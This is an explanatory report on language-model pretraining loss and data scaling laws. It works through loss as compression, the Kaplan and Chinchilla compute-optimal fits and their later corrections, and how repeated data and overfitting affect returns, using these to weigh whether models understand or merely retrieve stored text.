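# Returns to data scaling in language models and what they show about understanding

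## What loss measures, and two readings of why it falls

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. In pretraining, developers train a model to make these predictions on a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they train the base model further, for instance on tasks that a computer can grade. Data scaling means using more text in pretraining, and the return on it is better prediction. This return has been regular enough for researchers to fit curves to the results of small models and use those curves to estimate how well a larger model will predict.

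Researchers disagree about what the improvement consists of. Some hold that a model can keep getting better at predicting text only by working out what the text is about. Others think the model is storing more of other people's sentences and retrieving them well. The disagreement matters for forecasting what future models will do from the loss curves, because a model that only stores and retrieves text can produce only what somebody has already written, with some rephrasing.

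### From a sentence to a number

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens according to *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024). The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that turn a sequence of tokens into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen3 series, released in 2025, has 600 million parameters.

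The software engineer Ryan Greene describes pretraining in *Compression and Intelligence* (2026). The model's parameters start as random numbers. The model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns each one a probability based on the tokens before it. A formula turns these probabilities into a single number, the loss, which is high when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens that came next. The training program works backwards through the model to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the loss, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the sequence more likely. It repeats this with each new batch of text.

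The loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The calculation below adds a full stop and uses invented probabilities.

| Next token | Probability given | Negative natural log | In bits (log to base 2) |
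|---|---|---|---|
| really | 1/32 | 3.47 | 5 |
| like | 1/4 | 1.39 | 2 |
| chocolate | 1/128 | 4.85 | 7 |
| full stop | 1/4 | 1.39 | 2 |
| Average | | 2.77 | 4 |

Researchers also call the loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, so a model with a loss of 2.77 has a perplexity of 16. This means the model is on average as uncertain as if it faced 16 equally likely tokens. An untrained model that spread its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000 and a loss of 10.4, or about 15 bits per token.

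A technique called arithmetic coding can use a model's probabilities to compress the text into a file whose length is within a couple of bits of the total in the last column. Here that total is 16 bits for 23 characters, which take up 184 bits in an ordinary text file. Better prediction therefore produces a smaller file, and any compressor can also be used to make predictions.

Per-token figures depend on how a model's vocabulary splits the text. Suppose another model's vocabulary lacks "chocolate" and splits it into "choc" and "olate", and the model is almost certain of "olate" once it has seen "choc". The sentence's total loss is still 16 bits, but it is now spread over five tokens, which gives 3.2 bits per token and a perplexity of 9, even though the model predicts the sentence no better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the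 Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz makes this objection to comparing developers by perplexity, and adds that the figure covers only pretraining and so misses "at least half the picture". Dividing the total bits by the bytes of raw text (0.70 bits per byte in the example) corrects for differences in vocabulary, but not for the omission of post-training.

A model can lower its loss on its training text by memorizing it, so researchers measure loss on held-out text, which they keep out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI, for example, uses a fixed sample of its own code and has published the loss of 13 models on it. Greene instead tested the Qwen3 models on news articles from 2026 and Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026, both about a year newer than the models. He also included James Joyce's novel *Finnegans Wake*,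 and he compared the models with two ordinary compression programs, in bits per byte.

| Compressor | 2026 news | Encyclical | *Finnegans Wake* |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 3.03 | 2.74 | 3.68 |
| zstd | 2.47 | 2.38 | 3.25 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.71 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.66 | 0.61 | 1.96 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.87 |

The larger models are better at predicting text that did not exist when Alibaba trained them. The novel in the Joyce column came out in 1939 and may well be in the training text, yet the largest model needs three times as many bits per byte for it as for the news. That model may have memorized parts of the novel, but it cannot recite all of it.

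### Why loss cannot reach zero

Text is partly unpredictable. Suppose that after a certain phrase half of all writers use one word and half use another, and nothing earlier in the text indicates which. The best possible predictor gives each word a probability of one half, and its average loss is one bit, or 0.69 nats. A model that gives one word 0.9 and the other 0.1 has an average loss of 1.74 bits, because its loss rises more when the 0.1 word appears than it falls when the 0.9 word appears.

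In general, if P stands for the true probabilities of the next token given everything before it, and Q for the model's, then

average loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q).

H(P), the irreducible loss, is the entropy of the text, meaning the uncertainty that remains for a perfect predictor. D(P‖Q), the reducible loss, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. More parameters and more text can shrink only the reducible loss. A single measurement can't separate the two parts, so researchers estimate the irreducible loss from how loss levels off across many models. The irreducible loss also differs between kinds of text, so a loss of 2 on one test set may leave far more to learn than a loss of 2 on another.

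This floor applies only to new text. If a large enough model trains on the same text many times, it can memorise each word and give it a probability close to one, so its loss on that text can fall close to zero.

### The compression argument

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a prominent statement of the optimistic reading in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). He writes that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, "training a compressor (or, equivalently, predictor)" on a very large corpus. He therefore wants developers to track one another's progress by perplexity.

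Prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent, but it takes a further argument to show that either leads to understanding. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, a sceptic, gives that argument clearly in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023). He imagines a file with a million worked examples of arithmetic. Any compression program can shrink it somewhat, but the greatest compression probably comes from deriving the rules of arithmetic and writing a calculator, which can reproduce every example and also do sums that aren't in the file. Similarly, a program that knows force equals mass times acceleration can leave out many words when it compresses pages about physics. Because of this idea, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter has since 2006 paid a prize for ever smaller lossless versions of a one-gigabyte piece of Wikipedia. The zip format reduces it to about 300 megabytes, and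 the best entry when Chiang wrote had reached 115.

A model that has learned what numbers look like but cannot add has a loss of up to 3.3 bits on each digit of a sum's answer, or about 17 bits on a five-digit answer. Learning to add removes almost all of this loss, even on sums that nobody has written down before. Since training moves the parameters towards lower loss, it favours values that let the model add.

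A compressor can make its output very small by hiding the data in its own program, so Greene counts the size of the program as well as the output. The smallest Qwen3 model takes up 600 megabytes at one byte per parameter, which is far larger than the one-megabyte sample of news it was tested on. Greene extrapolates that the model beats zstd only on a body of news larger than about 2.88 gigabytes. Another method, prequential coding, avoids sending the parameters at all. The sender and receiver start from the same random parameters and train identical models in step. The sender encodes each batch of text with the current model, and then both train on that batch. The total code length is the sum of the losses along the training run, plus the size of a small program. A model that goes through its text once therefore has to predict every batch before it can store it, and storing a passage reduces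 later losses only if something similar appears again.

Further support comes from data that are not text at all. Delétang and colleagues, in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text, to compress fragments of photographs to 43.4% of their size and recorded speech to 16.4%. The purpose-built formats PNG and FLAC managed 58.5% and 30.3%. Stored sentences are of little use for predicting pixels, so the model must have some general ability to pick up regularities in whatever it is reading. This is still a long way from knowing what a photograph shows. (These percentages also leave out the size of the model.)

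The argument is weakest where it moves from the best possible compressor to an actual model. It describes what a predictor would have to do to get close to the lowest achievable loss. But training finds whatever parameters most easily lower the loss, so a real model may keep improving for a long time by learning shortcuts.

### The stored-text argument

Chiang thinks a language model is like a JPEG, an image format that saves space by discarding detail. If you had to fit the whole Web onto a server with one per cent of the space needed, he writes, you would keep statistical regularities and discard the exact words. A query would then return the gist of a page in new wording. We should also expect invented facts, because the program fills in what it discarded with something plausible. Chiang argues that readers take the new wording for comprehension because it would show comprehension in a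 student.

Chiang again uses arithmetic as evidence. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, almost always added two-digit numbers correctly but got only ten per cent of five-digit problems right, and its errors suggested that it did not carry the one. Chiang grants that this is not plain memorisation, since few web pages contain "245 + 821", but he calls it a superficial approximation of the real thing. The example shows that a model can become a far better predictor without finding the rules of arithmetic, though it does not show what models can do in 2026.

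In *Climbing towards NLU*, the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) go further and argue that no amount of text would be enough to learn meaning. They use "form" for the observable side of language, which includes marks on a page, sounds and gestures. They define meaning as the relation between linguistic expressions and the communicative intents that speakers use them to evoke, so understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. Because intents concern things outside language, they conclude that a system that has only ever received form has nothing from which to learn this relation.

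Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how islander B will answer islander A. It then cuts the cable and poses as B. It can manage small talk, but when A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only produce the sort of praise B used to give, and A supplies the meaning herself. When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, generated "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear problem.

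Bender and Koller's octopus does generalise. It groups words that occur in similar contexts and can compose new sentences, so they are not claiming that models only copy. But like the JPEG, the octopus has only earlier text to draw on, and both should fail in cases that earlier text does not cover.

Critics dispute the premise that meaning depends on contact with objects. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Piantadosi and Hill argue that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, so one can judge a model only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not by its training data or objective. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the numerical representations of words that models learn from text map onto those that other models learn from images, closely enough to identify the right visual concept. If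 so, text captures more of the world's structure than the octopus story implies, although someone still has to supply the images. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the form-only position, but it also reports that models recognize many implied meanings, such as the one in praising a colleague only for being on time. Recognizing these requires recovering the speaker's intent, which is how Bender and Koller define understanding.

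### Understanding as something testable

Part of this dispute is about definitions, which no experiment will settle. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that the octopus test does not even specify conditions for the two speakers. But Bender and Koller also make a prediction about behaviour, that a system trained on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test".

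In this report, memorised retrieval means producing an answer that the model stored because it, or a near copy, was in the training text. Generalisation means producing a right answer that the model had not stored, by using a pattern or procedure that also works on new cases. Understanding a subject, in the sense that a tester can check, means succeeding on unseen text about it, solving problems altered so that the familiar answer is wrong, and using procedures that work for many problems. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees and implies nothing about experience.

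With these definitions, the two arguments lead to different expectations, but only for some questions. Take a rare fact, such as the birthday of a minor official that appears on two web pages. A birthday can't be worked out from a rule, so on either argument a model has to store it, and a larger model's better accuracy on birthdays is evidence of more storage and little else. The arguments differ on questions that can be answered by a method, such as sums or deductions. If models only retrieve, their accuracy on these questions should also depend on how often close copies occur in the training text, whereas that dependence should be weak if they have learned the method.

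The same reasoning applies to repeated data. If a model is a store of text, training on the same text several times gives it a more accurate copy, and its predictions should improve on documents that share that text's facts and phrases. If it learns general regularities, it could also pick up one it missed the first time and improve on documents that share none of those facts or phrases.

Altered questions give the sharpest contrast. If a well-known riddle is changed so that its answer becomes trivial, a retriever will still give the famous answer. Bender and Koller cite an early case in which Niven and Kao found that the accuracy of Google's model BERT on an argument-comprehension test fell to chance once they added versions of the questions with one part negated.

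A model's capacity, which researchers have since measured in bits, is the most information it can store about its training text. A table of the sums of all 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers would take up roughly 18 gigabytes, about 30 times the size of the smallest Qwen3 model. A procedure for adding takes up the same small space however many sums there are. If a model is a store of text, it must drop or blur some of that text once it receives more than it can hold, and its recall of each document should get worse. On the compression argument, the same shortage should push a model towards rules, because they take up less space than lists.

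A model can both memorise its training text and generalise beyond it. Princeton's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* attributes approximate recall and generalisation to the same process of lossy compression, so calling a model a compressor does not decide between the two readings. Andrew Lampinen, in *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, recounts how Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that image-recognition networks that generalised successfully could also memorise completely random labels. He argues that memorisation may even help generalisation, because a model that stores the penguin as a special case can keep a simple rule for other birds. He accepts that language models often give the memorised answer to an altered version of a famous brainteaser, but thinks the problem may be limited to puzzles close to the original and leave reasoning elsewhere intact. Such a failure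 is therefore good evidence of retrieval on that puzzle but weak evidence about what the model does on other tasks.

### Why held-out text does not settle it

A low loss on a held-out document can't come from reciting that document, but it can still come from memorisation, because documents overlap. The capital of France, the wording of a software licence, the opening of the Declaration of Independence and the standard way to read a file in Python all occur on many pages, and holding back one page leaves the others in the training text. Greene's news articles were new in 2026, but most of the politicians, agencies and stock phrases in them were not. Part of the advantage of the larger Qwen3 models on that text must come from having learned more names.

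Loss is averaged over tokens, so it doesn't show where a gain came from. If a new model saves 100 bits on a held-out text of 1,000 tokens, its loss falls by 0.1 bits per token. Ten of the tokens may be obscure surnames that the new model has stored, each of which now takes 2 bits to encode instead of 12. Or the model may follow the text's argument a little better and save 0.1 bits on every token. The published loss would be the same in both cases.

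## Training sweeps: how loss falls with model size and data

The evidence that loss falls in a regular pattern with model size and data comes from training sweeps, in which researchers train many models that differ in the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. They record each model's final loss and fit a curve to the results. Developers rely on these curves because they can usually afford to train their largest models only once.

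Loss usually falls as a power law in the amount of data, D. If loss is proportional to 1/D^β, every doubling of the data multiplies the loss by the same factor, 2^−β. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the curve is a straight line, and β is its steepness.

### Early sweeps over data

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu ran some of the first large sweeps, reported in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They cut training sets into subsets, each about twice as large as the one before, searched for the best model size for each subset, and tested all the models on the same held-out data. For models that predict the next word, the loss followed a power law, falling with the amount of training text with an exponent of 0.066. Doubling the text therefore lowered the loss by 4.4%, and halving the loss would have taken about 39,000 times as much text.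 Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, at which halving the loss would take only four times or twice as much text. Translation, speech recognition and image recognition also followed power laws, with larger exponents than language modelling.

Two quite different network designs had almost exactly the same exponent on words. A better design or training algorithm typically lowered the whole curve by a few per cent without making it steeper.

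Hestness and colleagues also found that extra data stops helping a model too small to use it. A speech recogniser with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. The smooth power laws appeared only when the model grew along with the data.

### Splitting compute between size and data

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) mostly studied transformers, the network design behind today's language models. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion unique tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss fell as a power law, with an exponent of 0.076 for model size when data was plentiful and 0.095 for data when the model was large enough. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, and doubling the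 data lowered it by about 6%. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* trained models on web pages linked from Reddit and also measured their loss on books, Wikipedia and other text. Loss on the other text was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it fell as the loss on the Reddit-linked pages fell. The models were therefore learning more than the habits of those pages, although some of the improvement could have come from facts and stock phrases that recur across all these sources.

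A developer usually starts with a fixed amount of training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, the compute C is therefore roughly 6ND. If C is fixed, a model twice as large can train on only half as many tokens. Compute-optimal training means choosing the N and D that give the lowest loss for a given C.

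Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows with training compute C as C^0.73, and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice for two years. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

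Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind then ran a larger sweep for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Each model trained on less than one full pass of the text, so the training loss could stand in for held-out loss. They estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways.

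| Method | Exponent for size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Train each size for four different lengths, and find the lowest loss at each amount of compute | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fix nine compute budgets, vary the size within each, and find the bottom of a fitted parabola | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fit one formula for loss to all the runs | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, for comparison | 0.73 | 0.27 |

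All three methods imply that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, the model should be roughly three times larger and train on roughly three times as many tokens. Other researchers have used the parabola method most, but *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports that it is systematically biased because a parabola only approximates the true loss curve.

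Hoffmann and colleagues tested the advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of test texts, and did better on most question-answering tasks. The researchers warned that leakage might account for some of the improvement in loss, because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text as Gopher, and that text may have included more of the test passages. They therefore put more weight on the tasks.

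Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* puts the ratio at about 1.7 for GPT-3 and 1 for Gopher. The rule minimises only training compute. Developers who expect heavy use now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because they take less compute to run.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate, which sets how far training changes the parameters at each step. Developers usually raise it at the start of a run, during warmup, and then lower it gradually. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule for runs of every length. Later experiments showed that the schedule had little effect on the exponents, and that the difference came mainly from how the earlier study had treated small models.

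One cause was how the parameters were counted. Every language model has an embedding, a table with a row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of N, while Hoffmann and colleagues included it. The embedding is a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but it makes up about half of the total in a model with 10 million other parameters. Leaving it out makes small models look much smaller than they are and hardly changes the large ones, so the best size seems to rise more steeply with compute. To check this, Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, used Hoffmann's loss formula to simulate training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range. They left out the embeddings and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings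 counted and 0.74 without.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the disagreement with over 900 training runs, starting with a setup close to Kaplan's and correcting it step by step. These are the results on RefinedWeb, a dataset of web text.

| Setup | Exponent for size |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.84 |
| Also counts the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
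| Also shortens warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also matches the decay of the learning rate to each run | 0.57 |
| Drops the decay, and tunes batch size, learning rate and one other setting for each model size | 0.50 |

(Kaplan and colleagues had themselves measured 0.88, and a correction for batch size brought it down to the published 0.73.)

The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out of the compute count understated the total by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Kaplan and colleagues also used a warmup that raised the learning rate over the first 1.6 billion tokens of every run, more than the smallest models should have trained on in total. Those models had to keep training just to get through warmup, so the best number of tokens looked too high for small amounts of compute and seemed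 to grow too slowly as compute increased.

Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to how parameters were counted, while Porian and colleagues found that the training settings mattered about as much. In both explanations, distortions in small models changed the slope, which developers then extended to models over a hundred times larger. A measured exponent therefore depends partly on how well the researchers trained their smallest models.

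### The loss formula and a worked example

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to all their runs is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the estimated irreducible loss. A/N^α is the loss due to limited model size, because a model with N parameters can only approximate the true probabilities, even with unlimited text. B/D^β is the loss due to limited data, because the model has seen only D tokens and taken a finite number of training steps. Researchers estimate the five constants E, A, α, B and β from the sweep.

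Because the formula adds separate terms for model size and data, it predicts that extra data lowers loss by the same amount at any model size. Kaplan and colleagues used a different formula, in which the two terms interact and extra data helps small models less than large ones.

Two years later, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, tried to replicate the fit. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered the size, compute and loss of 240 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph. Their constants were quite different from DeepMind's. The table applies both sets to a model with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It also includes the more precise values they found in the source file of DeepMind's paper. Losses are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

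| | Hoffmann, as printed | Hoffmann, unrounded | Besiroglu refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Size term, A/N^α | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Data term, B/D^β | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Saved by doubling the parameters | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
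| Saved by doubling the data | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

The predicted losses are within 3% of each other, and the return to model size is nearly the same in every column. But the return to data is about 70% higher with the printed constants than with the refit. A 0.029-nat drop in loss lowers perplexity by 2.9%, and a 0.017-nat drop lowers it by 1.7%.

The refit is more trustworthy than the original fit. Besiroglu and colleagues noticed that Hoffmann and colleagues had given an 80% confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for one exponent, a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs. The mistake came from the fitting program, which averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before finding the best constants. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this. Rounding β to 0.28 also inflated the data term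 by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

The constants also have to agree with the advice on splitting compute, which can be checked from the table. The split is optimal when α times the size term equals β times the data term, because moving a little compute from size to data then gains nothing. With the refit, both products are about 0.028 for Chinchilla, so the model is close to optimal, as the other two methods had indicated. With the printed constants, the products are 0.028 and 0.046. This would imply that Chinchilla should have been smaller and trained on more text, at around 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the other two methods and DeepMind's own choice.

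The same condition explains why a single ratio can work for all compute budgets. If α and β are equal, it reduces to (D/N)^α = B/A, which doesn't involve C. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that a ratio of 20 with exponents near 0.35 requires B to be about 2.85 times A. These constants come from fits to particular models and text, so the ratio of 20 isn't universal and may be lower for cleaner text.

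The difference in E between the fits matters most for the question of what models learn. Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.25 nats under the printed constants and 0.16 under the refit. Claims that a model has already learned most of what text can teach, or that it still has much to learn, rely on an estimate of this kind.

### How much the fits leave open

The constants are still imprecise after the slip is corrected. The standard error of E in the refit is 0.03 nats, which is larger than the drop in loss from doubling the data. *Skaling* (2026) explains that E is hard to estimate precisely because the other constants can shift to offset a change in it, so quite different sets of constants fit a sweep almost equally well.

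Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much this matters for prediction. They used the usual method to fit the formula to four published sweeps, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and the sweep for Meta's Llama 3. They then searched for other constants that fitted each sweep at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the sweep. Within a single sweep, the fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for reaching the same loss. Some of this spread comes from the fitting method, which missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%, but a better method would not remove all of it. On artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best still differed by a factor of 75.

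These factors are so large because the curve is nearly flat close to the irreducible loss, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a very large difference in compute or data. For example, lowering Chinchilla's loss by 0.05 nats using more text alone would take training on 5.2 trillion tokens under the printed constants and 28 trillion under the refit.

Sweeps over small models can also be unreliable when researchers try too few combinations of hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate and batch size that they choose before training. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested its predictions on larger models with up to 268 million. At each scale, they tried random configurations of the settings and kept the best results. No scaling law was visible with 4 configurations per scale, and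 the results were still too noisy to fit reliably with 16. The law appeared with 64 but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

Small models need this much searching because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few settings will therefore tend to overstate the loss of the smallest models, which makes the fitted curve too steep. Lourie and colleagues found that how parameters were counted mattered little by comparison. This doesn't refute Pearce and Song, because Lourie and colleagues judged how well a fit predicts loss, not how it would divide a budget between model size and data.

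Long extrapolations were unreliable even after careful tuning. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit on independent samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, and the estimates of E varied widely. The treatment of E also affected a comparison between two places to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep its internal numbers in a stable range. The older arrangement eventually came out ahead if each design had its own E, but the newer one stayed ahead if they shared one. Sharing E seems more natural because both designs were predicting the same text, but the sweep could not show which fit was right, because both predicted the results of the largest models in the comparison about equally well.

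### Two meanings of diminishing returns

People often say that scaling has reached diminishing returns, but they can mean quite different things. The scaling law predicts one kind of diminishing returns. With the refitted constants and 70 billion parameters, each further doubling of Chinchilla's data lowers the loss by less than the doubling before it and needs twice as much new text.

| Training tokens | Saving in loss (nats) | Saving per extra trillion tokens |
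|---|---|---|
| 1.4 to 2.8 trillion | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| 2.8 to 5.6 trillion | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| 5.6 to 11.2 trillion | 0.010 | 0.002 |

Kaplan and colleagues used the phrase for what happens when only model size or only data grows. The term that stays fixed then limits how far the loss can fall. In this example, no amount of text can bring the loss below 1.90. A model that followed the law exactly would show the same pattern, so the pattern would not be a sign that scaling had stopped working.

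The other meaning of "diminishing returns" is that returns are worse than the law predicts. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a short piece on the writer Gwern's website, argues that this is what the phrase really means. This sense is more useful to a forecaster, but applying it requires knowing what the law predicts. If a developer doubled Chinchilla's training data and the loss fell by 0.02 nats, the drop would be smaller than the printed constants predict but larger than the refit predicts.

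A real shortfall from the trend can also have an ordinary cause, such as the choice of batch size or learning rate. In the 2017 sweeps, losses began to drift above the trend at 10% of the full dataset for word models and at 2% for character models. Hestness and colleagues investigated this as a fault and found that larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap.

The choice of formula can also create an apparent shortfall. Kaplan's power law for data has no term for irreducible loss. At 1.4 trillion tokens, about 60 times the largest dataset used to fit it, the law predicts a loss of 1.41, lower than either estimate of E. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different text and vocabularies. But any formula without a term for irreducible loss will eventually predict a loss that no model can reach, and a model that is still improving normally will then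 appear to fall short.

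## Repeated, filtered and redundant data

In the loss formula, D is the number of training tokens, whatever those tokens are, so it is the same for a trillion new tokens as for ten billion tokens repeated a hundred times. Developers don't have enough good text to use all their compute, so researchers have run training sweeps in which they repeat, filter or rewrite the text. The results are also evidence about what models learn, because a second pass over a passage can only help if the model missed something on the first.

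### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters on subsets of C4, a collection of web text. In some runs they fixed the compute and the model size and varied only how much of the text was unique. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on four passes over 44 billion tokens had only 0.5% higher loss on held-out text than one of the same size trained on 178 billion unique tokens. Scores on 19 language tasks, measured on smaller models, also showed no significant difference up to about four passes. With more passes the loss got clearly worse, and in some runs with 44 passes it began to rise midway through training.

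To describe this decline, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D in the formula with "effective data", the amount of new text that would have been worth as much. For U unique tokens and R repeats after the first pass, it is

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*)).

The reasoning is that a model learns part of what the text contains on each pass, so each repeat is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. The constant R\* sets how quickly the value decays. A fit to 182 runs gave an R\* of 15.4, so each repeat is worth about 6% less than the last. Because the value shrinks geometrically, the text can't be worth more than 16.4 times its own length in new text, however many times it is repeated.

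Suppose a developer has 100 billion unique tokens. The table applies the fitted constants to the data term.

| Passes | Tokens trained on | Effective tokens | Data term (nats) | Data term if all tokens were new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 0.124 | 0.120 |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion | 0.085 | 0.074 |
| 64 | 6.4 trillion | 1.61 trillion | 0.074 | 0.045 |

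The fourth pass is worth 85% as much as the first, and the sixteenth 39%. Going from 16 passes to 64 takes four times the compute and saves about 0.01 nats. (The full law also discounts parameters beyond the number that suits the unique text, which adds a little to the cost of repeating.)

A single pass leaves much unlearned when text is scarce. With only 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues more than halved the loss by using 20 to 60 times more parameters and passes than the one-pass optimum. This took about 7,000 times the compute. These runs repeated the whole dataset evenly. Repeating a small part of it many times can do more damage. Hernandez and colleagues found in 2022 that repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model significantly worse.

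### Why larger models overfit sooner

Effective data can only grow with more passes, so the formula can't describe a loss that rises, and Muennighoff and colleagues left outlying runs of that kind out of their fit. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, set out to model the rise. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. Their law counts a repeated token as fully as a new one but adds a penalty for overfitting, which is learning details of the training text that don't carry over to new text. The simplest version is

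L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1+R))^β + P·R·N/U.

The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. On runs with more than one pass over the data, the law with this penalty explained 95% of the variance in loss, compared with 58% for the effective-data law. A version with three more constants explained over 99%. In that version, doubling the repeats or the parameters more than doubles the penalty.

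The constants of the longer version show how much model size matters. The table gives the predicted change in loss, in nats, when training on 200 million unique tokens increases from 8 to 16 passes.

| | 50 million parameters | 250 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Data term | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Overfitting penalty | +0.04 | +0.34 |
| Net change | −0.11 | +0.19 |

The smaller model is still improving, while the larger one has started to get worse.

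This happens because text is partly unpredictable. After some phrases, for example, half of all writers use one word and half another. A repeated passage always continues with the same word, so a model can lower its training loss by memorising that word. It then becomes overconfident on new text, where the other word is just as likely. A small model has little room for such details, so further training mostly helps it learn patterns that occur in many places. A large model has room for both, and it can store more of the details when it has fewer unique tokens per parameter.

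Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved something similar in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* for a simplified model of text, in which each sequence has a part unique to it and a part that follows a general pattern. They showed that ordinary training can minimise the training loss by relying almost entirely on the unique part.

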